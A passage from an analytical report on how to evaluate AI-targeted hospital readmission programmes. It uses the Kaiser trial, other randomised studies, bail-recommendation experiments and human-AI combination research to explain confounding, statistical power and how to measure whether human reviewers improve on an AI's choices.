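This doesn't protect against confounding. The 2020 forest was trained on patients treated before and after the programme began, so if outcomes for some kind of patient had improved for another reason between those periods, its estimate of the programme's benefit would have included that improvement. The team recognised that randomised data would be better. One of the trials they proposed had three groups. Hospitals would choose patients by risk in the first group and by expected benefit in the second, and in the third they would extend the risk rule to people with a 10% to 25% risk.

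The 2022 trial was simpler and compared the programme with usual care among lower-risk patients. It tested whether the programme helps the people the model was meant to find, but not whether the model finds them better than a risk score or a random draw would. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of trial. Researchers can randomise patients to care with or without the AI, or they can use the AI to flag patients and then randomise the service among those flagged. The second design needs fewer patients, but a good result may be due entirely to the service.

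The trial offers a rough check on the 2020 forecasts. The team had estimated that if Kaiser chose the 20% of patients with the largest expected benefit at each level of risk, the programme would prevent one readmission for every 16 patients enrolled. In the trial, that would have meant a fall of about six percentage points in the readmission rate, to 2%. The raw difference was one readmission for every 200 patients. The check is rough because the forecast also covered high-risk patients, who have more readmissions to prevent, and the score used in 2022 may have differed from the earlier model. But even at the favourable end of the trial's confidence interval, the programme would have prevented only one readmission for every 64 patients.

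### Three estimates of one programme

Kaiser's data also allow two comparisons that don't use the random assignment, and they give very different answers.

| Comparison | Result | Apparent effect on readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom staff had earlier picked by hand, against patients they hadn't picked | Adjusted ratio 1.15 | 15% higher |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, earlier period against the trial period | 0.97 fell to 0.79 | 19% lower |
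| Random assignment | Adjusted ratio 0.94 (0.81 to 1.06) | 6% lower, possibly zero |

The first comparison alone might have led an evaluator to close the programme, and the second alone to declare it a success.

The first comparison makes the programme look harmful because staff picked sicker patients. The adjustment allowed for recorded illness, but a nurse can also see that someone struggles to stand or has nobody to collect them. The ratio of 1.15 suggests that staff noticed risks the records didn't contain, which may be to their credit, but it doesn't show whether they picked the patients whom the programme would help. At Universal Health Services the bias probably ran the other way, because healthier patients were more likely to finish the call.

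### Where the 19% came from

An observed-to-expected ratio of 0.97 means that patients were readmitted about as often as the risk model predicted. A ratio of 0.79 means that there were about a fifth fewer readmissions than predicted.

The programme can account for only a small part of this. If it cut readmissions by 6% among the half of patients assigned to it, and did nothing for the other half, the overall fall would be

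$$0.5 \times 6\% + 0.5 \times 0\% = 3\%$$

This would have taken the ratio from 0.97 to 0.94. The ratio actually fell by 19%, which leaves about 16 percentage points unexplained. Even if the true effect were a 19% cut, the favourable end of the confidence interval, the programme would explain only about half of the fall.

The control group provides more direct evidence. In the earlier period, 9.9% of the patients whom staff hadn't picked died or returned to hospital within 30 days. In the trial's control group, 8.3% did, which is 16% lower, although neither group was assigned to the programme. Staff had already taken some of the sickest people out of the earlier group by picking them, so we would expect that group to do slightly better than the control group, but it did worse.

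Random assignment should give both groups about the same expected readmission rate. If the ratio of observed to expected readmissions was 0.79 for the whole trial, a risk ratio of 0.94 implies ratios of about 0.81 in the control group and 0.77 in the programme group. The risk model would then have predicted about 23% too many readmissions among patients who got no extra help.

At La Crosse, nobody could tell whether the model had become less accurate or staff had prevented some of the readmissions it predicted. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain that a randomised control group avoids this problem because it is a fair sample of all the patients and none of them were assigned the extra help. Looking only at untreated patients isn't enough if staff chose whom to treat.

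The model may have overpredicted in 2022 because hospitals were admitting fewer people or keeping more under observation, because staff were recording more illnesses, or because the patients had changed after the pandemic. Any of these would have lowered the ratio in both groups, and the overall ratio can't distinguish between these causes.

The programme might also have helped the control group, for example if doctors who saw it working began to arrange earlier appointments for everyone. In that case the randomised comparison would understate the benefit. But this seems very unlikely to explain the fall, because the programme would have had to cut readmissions by about 16% among patients who weren't in it and by only a further 6% among those who were.

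In their abstract, Marafino and colleagues report that the difference between the randomised groups was not significant, but that "however" the observed-to-expected ratio fell significantly and stayed low. They conclude more modestly that a health system can feasibly use this kind of machine learning on a large scale to improve how it targets care, and the trial does support feasibility. But the significance of the fall means only that chance is a poor explanation for it. The control group gives readers a strong reason not to take the fall as evidence for the programme, which would be an easy mistake to make.

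### Intention-to-treat analysis when case managers can say no

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to. The programme group therefore includes patients whose referrals the case manager closed, as well as those who refused or never answered the calls.

The results include people who never had the programme because random assignment makes the two groups alike only if nobody is removed. If the researchers dropped the closed referrals, they would be comparing patients whom case managers had approved with a control group that no case manager had reviewed. The ratio of 1.15 shows how misleading staff selection can be.

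The disadvantage is that the measured effect gets diluted, as it does at a risk cut-off that staff don't always follow. Overrides and refusals mean that less of the programme group takes part. A doctor may also refer a control patient to the programme. Trial researchers call it crossover when patients get the care meant for the other group.

If taking part cuts readmissions by 10%, and 60% of the programme group but nobody in the control group takes part, a trial would show a 6% cut, as Kaiser's did. But a programme that reached everyone and cut readmissions by 6% would have given the same result, and chance could have produced it even if the programme had no effect. Marafino and colleagues name the "human in the loop" as one of the difficulties.

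But whether overrides dilute the effect depends on which referrals the case managers close. In a hypothetical programme group of 5,000 patients, calling everyone would prevent 50 readmissions, but the case managers close 2,000 of the referrals.

| Referrals the case managers close | Readmissions prevented | Patients called for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A random 2,000 | 30 | 100 |
| 2,000 patients whom the calls wouldn't have helped | 50 | 60 |
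| The 2,000 who would have benefited most | 10 | 300 |

In the second row, the case managers avoided two-fifths of the calls without losing any of the benefit, while in the third they ruined a decent programme. Staff closed the same share of referrals in all three programmes, so the override rate alone wouldn't be enough to judge their decisions.

The trial's 6% includes the unknown effect of those decisions. It is an estimate of the programme effect, which combines the effects of the model, the case managers and the calls. To measure the oversight effect, Kaiser would have needed a third group of patients whose referrals nobody could close.

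### How many patients a trial needs

For a trial with two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of patients in each is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the readmission rate expected without the programme and $p_2$ is the rate with it. The two $z$ values are 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so the squared bracket is about 7.85.

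A 10% relative cut from 8.2% would bring the rate down to 7.38%. The formula gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0753 + 0.0684)}{0.0082^2} \approx 16{,}800$$

With about 5,000 patients in each group, Kaiser's trial had an 80% chance of detecting an 18% cut, from 8.2% to 6.7%, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a 10% cut. It was therefore a reasonable size for detecting the large benefit that the 2020 forecasts gave the team reason to expect, but too small to settle whether there was a modest one. An 80% chance of detecting a 10% cut would have required 16,800 patients in each group, which would have taken a little over two years at Kaiser's 2022 enrolment rate.

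The sample size formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so a trial needs many more patients to detect a smaller effect. If the programme cuts readmissions by 10% among people who take part, but case managers turn away a random 40% of patients, the trial has to detect a 6% cut. That takes about 47,500 patients in each group, nearly three times as many as a 10% cut would need.

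Kaiser had good reason to study lower-risk patients, since they account for most readmissions, but any given relative benefit is much harder to detect among them. In a higher-risk group with a 27% readmission rate, a trial would need only about 4,100 patients per arm to detect a 10% relative reduction.

Nercessian and colleagues suggest a way to recruit fewer patients for a new trial when a hospital updates its model. Researchers can reuse the earlier trial's data on people whom both the old and the new model would have flagged, so they need to recruit fully only among people whom the new model alone flags. In simulated trials of breast cancer screening, this cut recruitment by 46.6%. The method requires, among other conditions, that clinicians follow or override the two models to a similar extent. Case managers who learn to distrust the old model and then trust its replacement would break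 that condition, so a hospital that wants to reuse data needs to record its overrides.

### Other randomised trials

The Kaiser result is less surprising given the results of other trials of discharge programmes. Neither the Camden trial nor the trial of 93,379 commercially insured adults by Duru and colleagues found a benefit.

*Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* (Donzé, John and colleagues, 2023) reports TARGET-READ, a trial at four Swiss hospitals. The researchers selected patients without AI, using a simple score based on six facts available at discharge. Before a patient in the programme group went home, a nurse checked their medicines, spent 15 minutes teaching them about their main illnesses and planned a visit to their doctor. The nurse then phoned on about the third and fourteenth days. Of the 1,386 patients in the trial, 21.0% of the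 programme group and 19.3% of the control group died or had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. The programme group's rate was 1.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 5.9 higher).

Missed care can't explain this result. Staff checked the medicines of 98% of the programme group and reached 661 of its 692 patients for the first call. The researchers also ran a per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who received the care as planned. Programme patients had to receive at least one of the two calls to be included. This would tend to exclude people who died or went back to hospital in the first days, while keeping similar patients in the control group. That should have made the programme look better than it was, but the analysis still showed no benefit.

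More patients died in the programme group (32) than in the comparison group (18). Donzé and colleagues doubt that the programme caused the difference, because the programme group included more nursing-home residents and the difference disappeared when they excluded those residents. Chance is also a plausible explanation, as death was one of many secondary outcomes.

The formula closely reproduces TARGET-READ's planned sample size. The researchers expected 27% of control patients to die or return to hospital and hoped to cut that rate by a quarter. The formula gives 618 patients per group, and allowing for a 10% loss raises that to about the 690 they planned. But the control group's actual rate was only 19.3%, which would have required about 940 patients per group before any losses. The trial therefore had less statistical power than planned, though its confidence interval still excludes a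 cut of a quarter.

A trial in Singapore came closer to a positive result. *Transitional care for the highest risk patients* reports that 28.5% of the programme group returned within 30 days, against 33.4% of the control group. The interval for the difference ran from 11.2 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The programme may well have worked, but the researchers had planned to detect a difference of ten points and acknowledge that they had too few patients to detect five. By the formula, detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,400 patients in each group.

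Reviews that pool many trials report more favourable results. *Electronic Health Record Interventions to Reduce Risk of Hospital Readmissions* (Pattar, Ackroyd and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 randomised trials of programmes that staff delivered at least partly through electronic records. Many involved monitoring patients at home, and the most common diagnosis was heart failure. In the 41 trials that reported 30-day readmissions for any cause, the pooled odds ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). In Kaiser's control group, that odds ratio would lower the readmission rate from 8.2% to about 6.9%, a fall that the Kaiser trial doesn't rule out.

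The programmes' effects varied widely around the average. Pattar and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect of a new programme in a new setting would probably lie. It runs from 0.34 to 2.06, so a new programme could do anything from cutting the odds of readmission by two-thirds to doubling them, and a hospital can't learn much from this about its own plans.

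The same review's figures on human involvement don't bear on whether anyone should supervise an AI. The pooled odds ratio was 0.88 for programmes that health professionals supported entirely and 0.78 for the rest, and only the second was statistically significant. But the difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), and most of the rest were programmes in which patients or their families did some of the work.

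*Assessing the impact of intermediate care interventions on healthcare and patient-related outcomes*, an overview of reviews, includes 12 reviews that pooled results on return visits. Nine of them found fewer readmissions. The estimates include relative reductions of 9% for virtual wards (where a hospital team looks after people at home), 28% for programmes based on phone calls and 37% for programmes that combine several kinds of help. Reviews of the same subject often include the same trials, so these nine are much weaker evidence than nine favourable trials would be.

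The Kaiser confidence interval excludes cuts of 28% or more, at least for lower-risk patients in a health system that already coordinates their care. Small trials with disappointing results may also be less likely to be published. Pattar and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but 15 of their 41 trials had 204 patients or fewer, and checks for missing trials aren't very reliable when results vary this much. Some discharge programmes probably do prevent readmissions, but the large trials suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume its own does.

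### Ranking by benefit outside Kaiser

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of benefit and risk rankings so far, though it wasn't randomised. It covered 9,266 high-risk adults on Medicaid in Washington State. One set of clinics kept ranking patients by risk, while another switched to ranking them by expected benefit from the same kind of support. The staff who contacted patients didn't know which method had produced their list, so enthusiasm for the new method couldn't have affected their work. In a difference-in-differences analysis, emergency visits and hospital stays fell by 92.4 more per 1,000 patient-months at the clinics that switched than at those that didn't.

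That would be a very large gain from just reordering a list, and there are reasons to doubt it. The health system and Waymark, the company that provides the support, jointly chose which clinics would switch, partly based on which were ready. Several of the researchers work for Waymark, which earns money when hospital visits fall. Sheth and colleagues call their main result an intention-to-treat analysis, but such an analysis protects against bias only when the groups are assigned at random.

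The published figures also suggest that the support was not the only difference. Staff engaged 2,845 patients (31%), with similar rates in both sets of clinics. Among these patients, visits fell by an extra 208.4 per 1,000 patient-months, which accounts for about 64 of the overall 92.4. The other 28 or so must have come from patients staff never engaged. The two rankings left out different people, which may explain some of this, but another change at the clinics that switched could also have caused it.

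A trial at Michigan Medicine, a hospital system, is better suited to testing the scores themselves. The University of Michigan's *Hospital Readmissions Risk Prediction and Prevention (HARPP)* describes how, for three months, a lottery replaces a rule based on the LACE risk score in deciding who gets a phone call after discharge. Because the lottery ignores all the scores, some patients at every level of each score will get a call and others won't. The researchers can therefore compare LACE, Epic's model and their own on the same patients, and check whether the calls help more where their model predicts a larger benefit.

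Three months of calls at one hospital system probably won't include the tens of thousands of patients needed to detect a modest effect on readmissions, and finding out who benefits most usually takes even more patients. Comparing how well the scores predict readmission is easier, and Michigan plans to adopt whichever model performs best. If it judges them on prediction alone, it could choose a model that is best at identifying patients whose readmission a phone call won't prevent.

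## Comparing the human alone, the AI alone and the two together

Kaiser Permanente's trial couldn't measure the effect of case managers' oversight because it had no group in which the model's choices were final. Most trials of supervised AI also lack such a group.

A hospital could fill it by running a trial with four arms. The rates below are for the invented hospital in the first section, in the version where the reviewers do harm.

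| Arm | Who picks patients for the extra calls | Readmission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Nobody, as there are no extra calls | 9.5% |
| Staff alone | Case managers, without any AI | 9.2% |
| AI alone | The software, and nobody can change its list | 8.7% |
| AI with staff | The software proposes and case managers decide | 9.0% |

The last three arms all have the same number of calls to give out. Each question needs its own pair of arms.

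| Question | Subtraction | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the whole programme work? (programme effect) | AI with staff − usual care | −0.5 |
| Did human oversight help? (oversight effect) | AI with staff − AI alone | +0.3 |
| Did the AI help the staff? | AI with staff − staff alone | −0.2 |
| Which picks better without the other? | AI alone − staff alone | −0.5 |

At this hospital the programme works and the AI helps the staff, but its choices are better without their changes. A trial comparing staff who use the AI with usual care would show the half-point benefit but not the harm from those changes.

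Hospitals have understandable reasons for leaving out the AI-alone arm. The law, or caution, may require a person to make the final decision. The arm would also be expensive. By the formula used for Kaiser's trial, detecting a 0.3-point difference would take about 141,000 patients in each arm. Ben-Michael and Greiner worked out how much one can learn about the AI alone from an experiment in which a human makes every decision.

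### Hiding a risk score from a judge

The example comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise or to require cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. These formulas are much simpler than a modern AI model, but the method works for any system that makes recommendations.

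The researchers had the recommendation calculated for every case and showed it to the judge in a random half. The judge made the decision in every case. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, 943 with the recommendation hidden and 948 with it shown.

Next, they defined a correct decision by what the person would have done if released without bail. If the outcome is a new arrest, a false negative is releasing someone who is then arrested again, and a false positive is requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again without it. The correct decisions are releasing someone who is not arrested again (a true negative) and requiring bail from someone who would otherwise have been arrested again (a true positive).

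The researchers measured each kind of mistake as a share of all cases and combined them:

$$\text{error} = \text{false negatives} + \ell \times \text{false positives}$$

The weight $\ell$ is how bad an unnecessary bail decision is compared with a release that leads to a new arrest. If $\ell$ is 1, the formula gives the misclassification rate, the share of decisions that were wrong.

Nobody can count the false positives, because once the judge has required bail, there is no way to see what the person would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects any decision that changes or hides the outcome used to evaluate it.

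### What the experiment can measure exactly

The effect of showing the recommendation can be measured exactly (apart from chance), even though the number of false positives is unknown. Everyone who would stay out of trouble if released is either a true negative or a false positive, depending on what the judge decides. Random assignment makes the share of such people the same in both groups, on average:

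$$FP_{\text{shown}} + TN_{\text{shown}} = FP_{\text{hidden}} + TN_{\text{hidden}}$$

Rearranging gives

$$FP_{\text{shown}} - FP_{\text{hidden}} = -(TN_{\text{shown}} - TN_{\text{hidden}})$$

True negatives are visible, because the judge released those people and they weren't arrested again. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group, with 570 true negatives when the recommendation is hidden and 590 when it is shown. The judge must have made 20 fewer false positives with the recommendation, whether the number fell from 100 to 80 or from 200 to 180. (One line of the journal version lacks the minus sign, but the theorem after it is correct.)

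In Dane County, the recommendation changed some decisions. The judge's decision matched it in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was shown. But Ben-Michael and Greiner found no significant change in false negatives, false positives or the two combined. A hospital that measured only how often staff followed its AI could not tell whether the AI reduced their errors.

The result doesn't rule out a modest improvement. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points for the misclassification rate, before any adjustment for people's records. The researchers also used interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present the analysis as an illustration of the method.

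### An AI-alone system that nobody used

The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case, so they could compare it with the judge's decision. The counts below come from the Ben-Michael and Greiner preprint and cover the group in which the judge didn't see the recommendation.

| Judge's decision | Formula's recommendation | Cases | Outcome if released without bail |
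|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 | Seen |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Never seen |
| Release | Cash bail | 195 | Seen |
| Cash bail | Release | 89 | Never seen |

The comparison depends on the 195 cases and the 89 cases in which the judge and the formula disagreed. Where they agreed, both were right or both were wrong, so those cases don't affect which was more accurate.

Suppose 137 of the 195 people stayed out of trouble. The formula would have required bail from all 137 unnecessarily. The judge required bail from the 89 people the formula would have released, and between none and all of those decisions were unnecessary. The formula alone would therefore have produced between 48 and 137 more false positives than the judge, a difference of 5 to 15 percentage points.

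The misclassification rate is less clear. The formula would have been right about the other 58 of the 195 cases, so it would have made 79 more mistakes than the judge on these. On the 89 cases, it could have made anywhere from 89 fewer mistakes than the judge to 89 more. Its overall misclassification rate could therefore be anywhere from about one percentage point lower than the judge's to 18 points higher.

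Limits like these are called bounds. They are narrow when the human rarely takes action that the AI advises against, because that is the only kind of disagreement that hides the outcome. The cases where the judge saw the recommendation also help to narrow the bounds, because the judge took action against the formula's advice less often in those cases (70 of 948).

The real results had the same pattern as this example. Ben-Michael and Greiner found that using the formula alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail decisions. When the outcome was a new arrest, they could conclude that the judge was better overall only if an unnecessary bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new arrest. The formula was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

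They also gave the same facts about each person to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and asked it to decide. It too would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so this is weak evidence about what a language model could do now. But it shows that researchers can test a new system on an old experiment if they can calculate what the system would have recommended.

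The judge's advantage on false positives is easy to overinterpret, because a rule of releasing everybody would produce none, and any system stricter than the judge is likely to do worse on this measure. In the cases where the judge didn't see the formula's recommendation, the formula recommended bail in 36% and the judge required it in 25%. The formula's strictness does count against it, though, because it didn't significantly reduce false negatives.

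How well the method works also depends on whether the human is stricter or more lenient than the AI. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial of the same assessment in Utah, where the judges were stricter than the assessment. They required cash bail against its advice in 52.7% of all cases when they didn't see the recommendation, and in 46.1% when they did. With so many outcomes hidden, the bounds on false positives would be about 46 percentage points wide. The researchers instead assume that they can adjust for everything that influenced the judges. That is more believable in Utah than in most places, because the judges decided from paper files that the researchers also had.

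### Applying the method to readmissions

A hospital could run the same experiment by calculating the AI's recommendation for every patient but showing it to case managers for only a random half of the patients.

| | Bail | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Require cash bail or release | Enrol the patient for calls or not |
| Outcome that defines a right decision | New arrest if released without bail | Return within 30 days without the calls |
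| False negative | Released, then arrested again | Left out, then returns |
| False positive | Bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble | Calls for someone who would have stayed at home anyway |
| Never seen | What people required to pay bail would have done without it | What enrolled patients would have done without the calls |

Suppose there are 1,000 patients in each half and enough staff to call 300 of them. Of the 700 patients not called, 70 return to hospital when the recommendation is hidden and 56 when it is shown. That is 14 fewer false negatives and 14 more true negatives, so there must also be 14 fewer false positives. The misclassification rate therefore falls by 2.8 percentage points.

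But the hospital may not have prevented any readmissions, since those 14 patients might return despite the calls. Ben-Michael and Greiner acknowledge that their method accounts only for what would happen without the intervention.

Imai and colleagues sort people into four groups according to what they would do with and without the intervention. In a programme that calls patients to prevent readmission, "safe" patients stay at home either way, and "preventable" patients return to hospital only if nobody calls. "Hopeless" patients return either way. "Backlash" patients return only if someone calls, perhaps because a nurse hears about a swollen leg and sends them in. The court method counts enrolling a hopeless patient as a correct decision, although the calls don't prevent the readmission.

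The hospital can avoid this problem by comparing readmissions in the two halves. That would measure whether the AI helped the staff, but not the oversight effect. Worst-case bounds are too wide to be much help with an effect so small. Suppose case managers override the AI for 100 of 1,000 patients, about as often as Corewell's nurses changed risk scores, and 20 of the 100 return. If the AI's recommendations had stood, anywhere from none to all of the 100 might have returned. The readmission rate under the AI alone could have been between two percentage points lower and eight points higher, while the oversight effect is perhaps a few tenths of a point. The hospital could estimate that effect by randomly blocking some overrides.

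Two of the method's assumptions are also harder to satisfy in a hospital. One is that the recommendation affects patients only through the decision to enrol them, which fails if a ward doctor sees the risk score and changes a patient's medicines. The other is that one case doesn't affect another. A judge can release any number of people, but when a programme has 300 places, giving a place to a patient whose score is visible may take it from a patient whose score is hidden. The hospital could prevent this by reserving 150 places for each half.

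### What happened when researchers tested all three

Laboratory experiments can easily include an AI-alone arm, because nobody gets hurt if the AI is wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

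Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this can happen.

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people working with the AI were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but four points less accurate than the AI alone. A study that compared only people alone and people with the AI would have reported that the teamwork succeeded. On birds, people and the AI together were 17 points more accurate than the AI alone.

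The same pattern held across the experiments. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did an average of 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A hospital would therefore want to know whether its case managers pick patients better than its model does, but few hospitals seem to have measured this.

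The average of −0.23 probably makes combinations look slightly worse than they are. The researchers compared each combination with either the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better in the same experiment, and that better result will sometimes have been partly due to chance. The experiments also varied enormously, and many involved tasks very unlike hospital work. In an earlier survey of this kind of research, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) list tasks such as estimating the number of jellybeans in a picture and choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. They warn that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones.

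People in these experiments also had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Combinations tended to do better in those conditions, though the difference could be due to chance. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, the combination was clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, it tended to be better.

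None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. If feedback does help, readmission programmes are a bad place to learn because they provide little of it. A case manager who turns a patient away finds out weeks later, if at all, whether the patient was readmitted, and if she enrols the patient, she never finds out whether the calls were necessary.

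### Doctors with a newer model

The models in those experiments are old now. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors working in dermatology with an assistant built on Llama 4 Scout, a model that clinics can run on their own computers. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, the doctor saw the assistant's answer, which cited passages from guidelines or a textbook in support, and could then change their own.

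With the assistant's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues note that the doctors still didn't exceed the assistant's accuracy. The assistant alone scored about 86% on the pool of questions, and the counts in the paper imply 87.5% on the ones these doctors answered.

| | Correct answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
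|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors with the assistant | 608 | 82.6% |
| Assistant alone | 644 | 87.5% |

Doctors using the assistant were 12 points more accurate than doctors alone, but five points less accurate than the assistant alone. They were right in 31 cases where the assistant was wrong, and wrong in 67 cases where it was right.

Doctors caught fewer of the assistant's mistakes when its citations seemed to support it. In 48 cases, the doctor started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. The doctor kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, but they suggest that evidence meant to help a reviewer check the AI can make the reviewer less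 critical.

The comparison may make the assistant look better than it is, because the study used only the questions for which the assistant rated the text it found as relevant and sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. The doctors also weren't allowed to look anything up, and some of their improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time. With real patients, a doctor might notice something that isn't in the written description. On the other hand, Llama 4 Scout wasn't the best model available. GPT-5, given the same search tools, answered 93% of the wider pool of questions correctly, which would leave a reviewer fewer mistakes to catch.

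Human judgement can still contain useful information when people use it badly. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from people and AI systems gave more accurate results than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. Nobody reviewed the AI's answers, so the study didn't test oversight. But it suggests that in Chanda's study, a formula combining the doctors' first answers with the assistant's might have been more accurate than the assistant alone.

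### The Swedish mammography trial

The best-known recent trial of AI with human readers is MASAI, a Swedish study of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women, who were randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's scan. In the AI group, AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each scan, except for those with the highest risk, which two radiologists read.

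Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but that difference could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, adds that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

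The 80.5% is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared between screenings, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if no fewer appear between screenings. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, an increase of 1.4, while cancers between screenings fell by only 0.2. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably wouldn't have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some of them might never have caused harm. The position paper favours the first possibility, because most were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

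This is much stronger evidence than any readmission programme has produced for its AI. It supports using AI with radiologists over using two radiologists without AI. It doesn't show what the radiologists added to the AI, because at least one radiologist read each scan. The AI alone might have found fewer or more cancers, and might have raised many more false alarms.

Researchers can partly fill that gap with stored scans. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) describes a test of one AI system on 13,896 old examinations, including 1,254 from women with cancer. When the AI was set to raise false alarms as often as the first radiologist had, it found 68.3% of the cancers, and the radiologist had found 68.6%. This kind of test works because reading a scan doesn't change whether the woman has a tumour, whereas a follow-up call may change whether a patient returns to hospital.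 The test can still miss some of the AI's successes, because if the AI flags a tumour that both radiologists overlooked, the finding counts as correct only if the cancer is diagnosed later.

Such results also go out of date. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares the version of the software used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Both versions gave the highest score to about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings.

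Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the human and AI judgements separate. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could therefore see what each reader would have flagged alone, and fewer of the scans that only the AI flagged went unchecked.

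A readmission programme could copy the first part cheaply by having case managers write down whom they would enrol before they see the AI's list. The hospital would then know what the staff alone and the AI alone would have chosen for every patient. It could randomly enrol some of the patients they disagreed on and find out whether the staff or the AI had picked the people whom the calls helped.

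## Experiments that change the human's power to overrule

Hospitals that supervise an AI system can easily report an override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, and a sign-off rate, the share that a reviewer has dealt with before they take effect. Neither shows whether the reviewers did any good. A low override rate can mean that the model is good or that nobody reads its output closely. A reviewer can reach a sign-off rate of 100% by clicking "approve" for every patient without opening any records.

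Suppose two hospitals each discharge 1,000 patients and have enough staff to call 300 of them. The software picks the 300, and reviewers replace 30 of these with patients they choose. If nobody had changed the list, 90 patients at each hospital would have returned.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Readmissions that calls would have prevented among the 30 taken off | 1 | 4 |
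| Readmissions that calls prevented among the 30 put on | 4 | 1 |
| Readmission rate with the software's list unchanged | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Readmission rate after review | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Oversight effect (points) | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The reviewers prevented three readmissions at Hospital A and caused three at Hospital B. To tell the two hospitals apart, someone has to find out what happens when the reviewers' changes don't take effect.

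### A retailer that ignored some of its buyers' overrides

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with an American car-parts retailer to test whether its buyers were right to overrule its software. The software flagged slow-selling parts for removal from the shelves, but the buyers could keep any part they liked, and they rejected more than half of the recommendations. For each part, the company followed the buyers' decisions in most stores and ignored them in a randomly chosen minority.

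The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Both groups of stores had the same software and the same buyers, and only the buyers' power to overrule the software differed, so this is an effect of oversight, although it was measured in profit instead of readmissions.

The buyers did much better with new parts, where their overrides raised profits by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The software had no sales history for these parts, while the buyers could ask suppliers what was selling. But most parts were older, so losses on those outweighed the gains. Hospital reviewers might likewise help most with patients who have little medical history on file, such as people who have just moved to the area.

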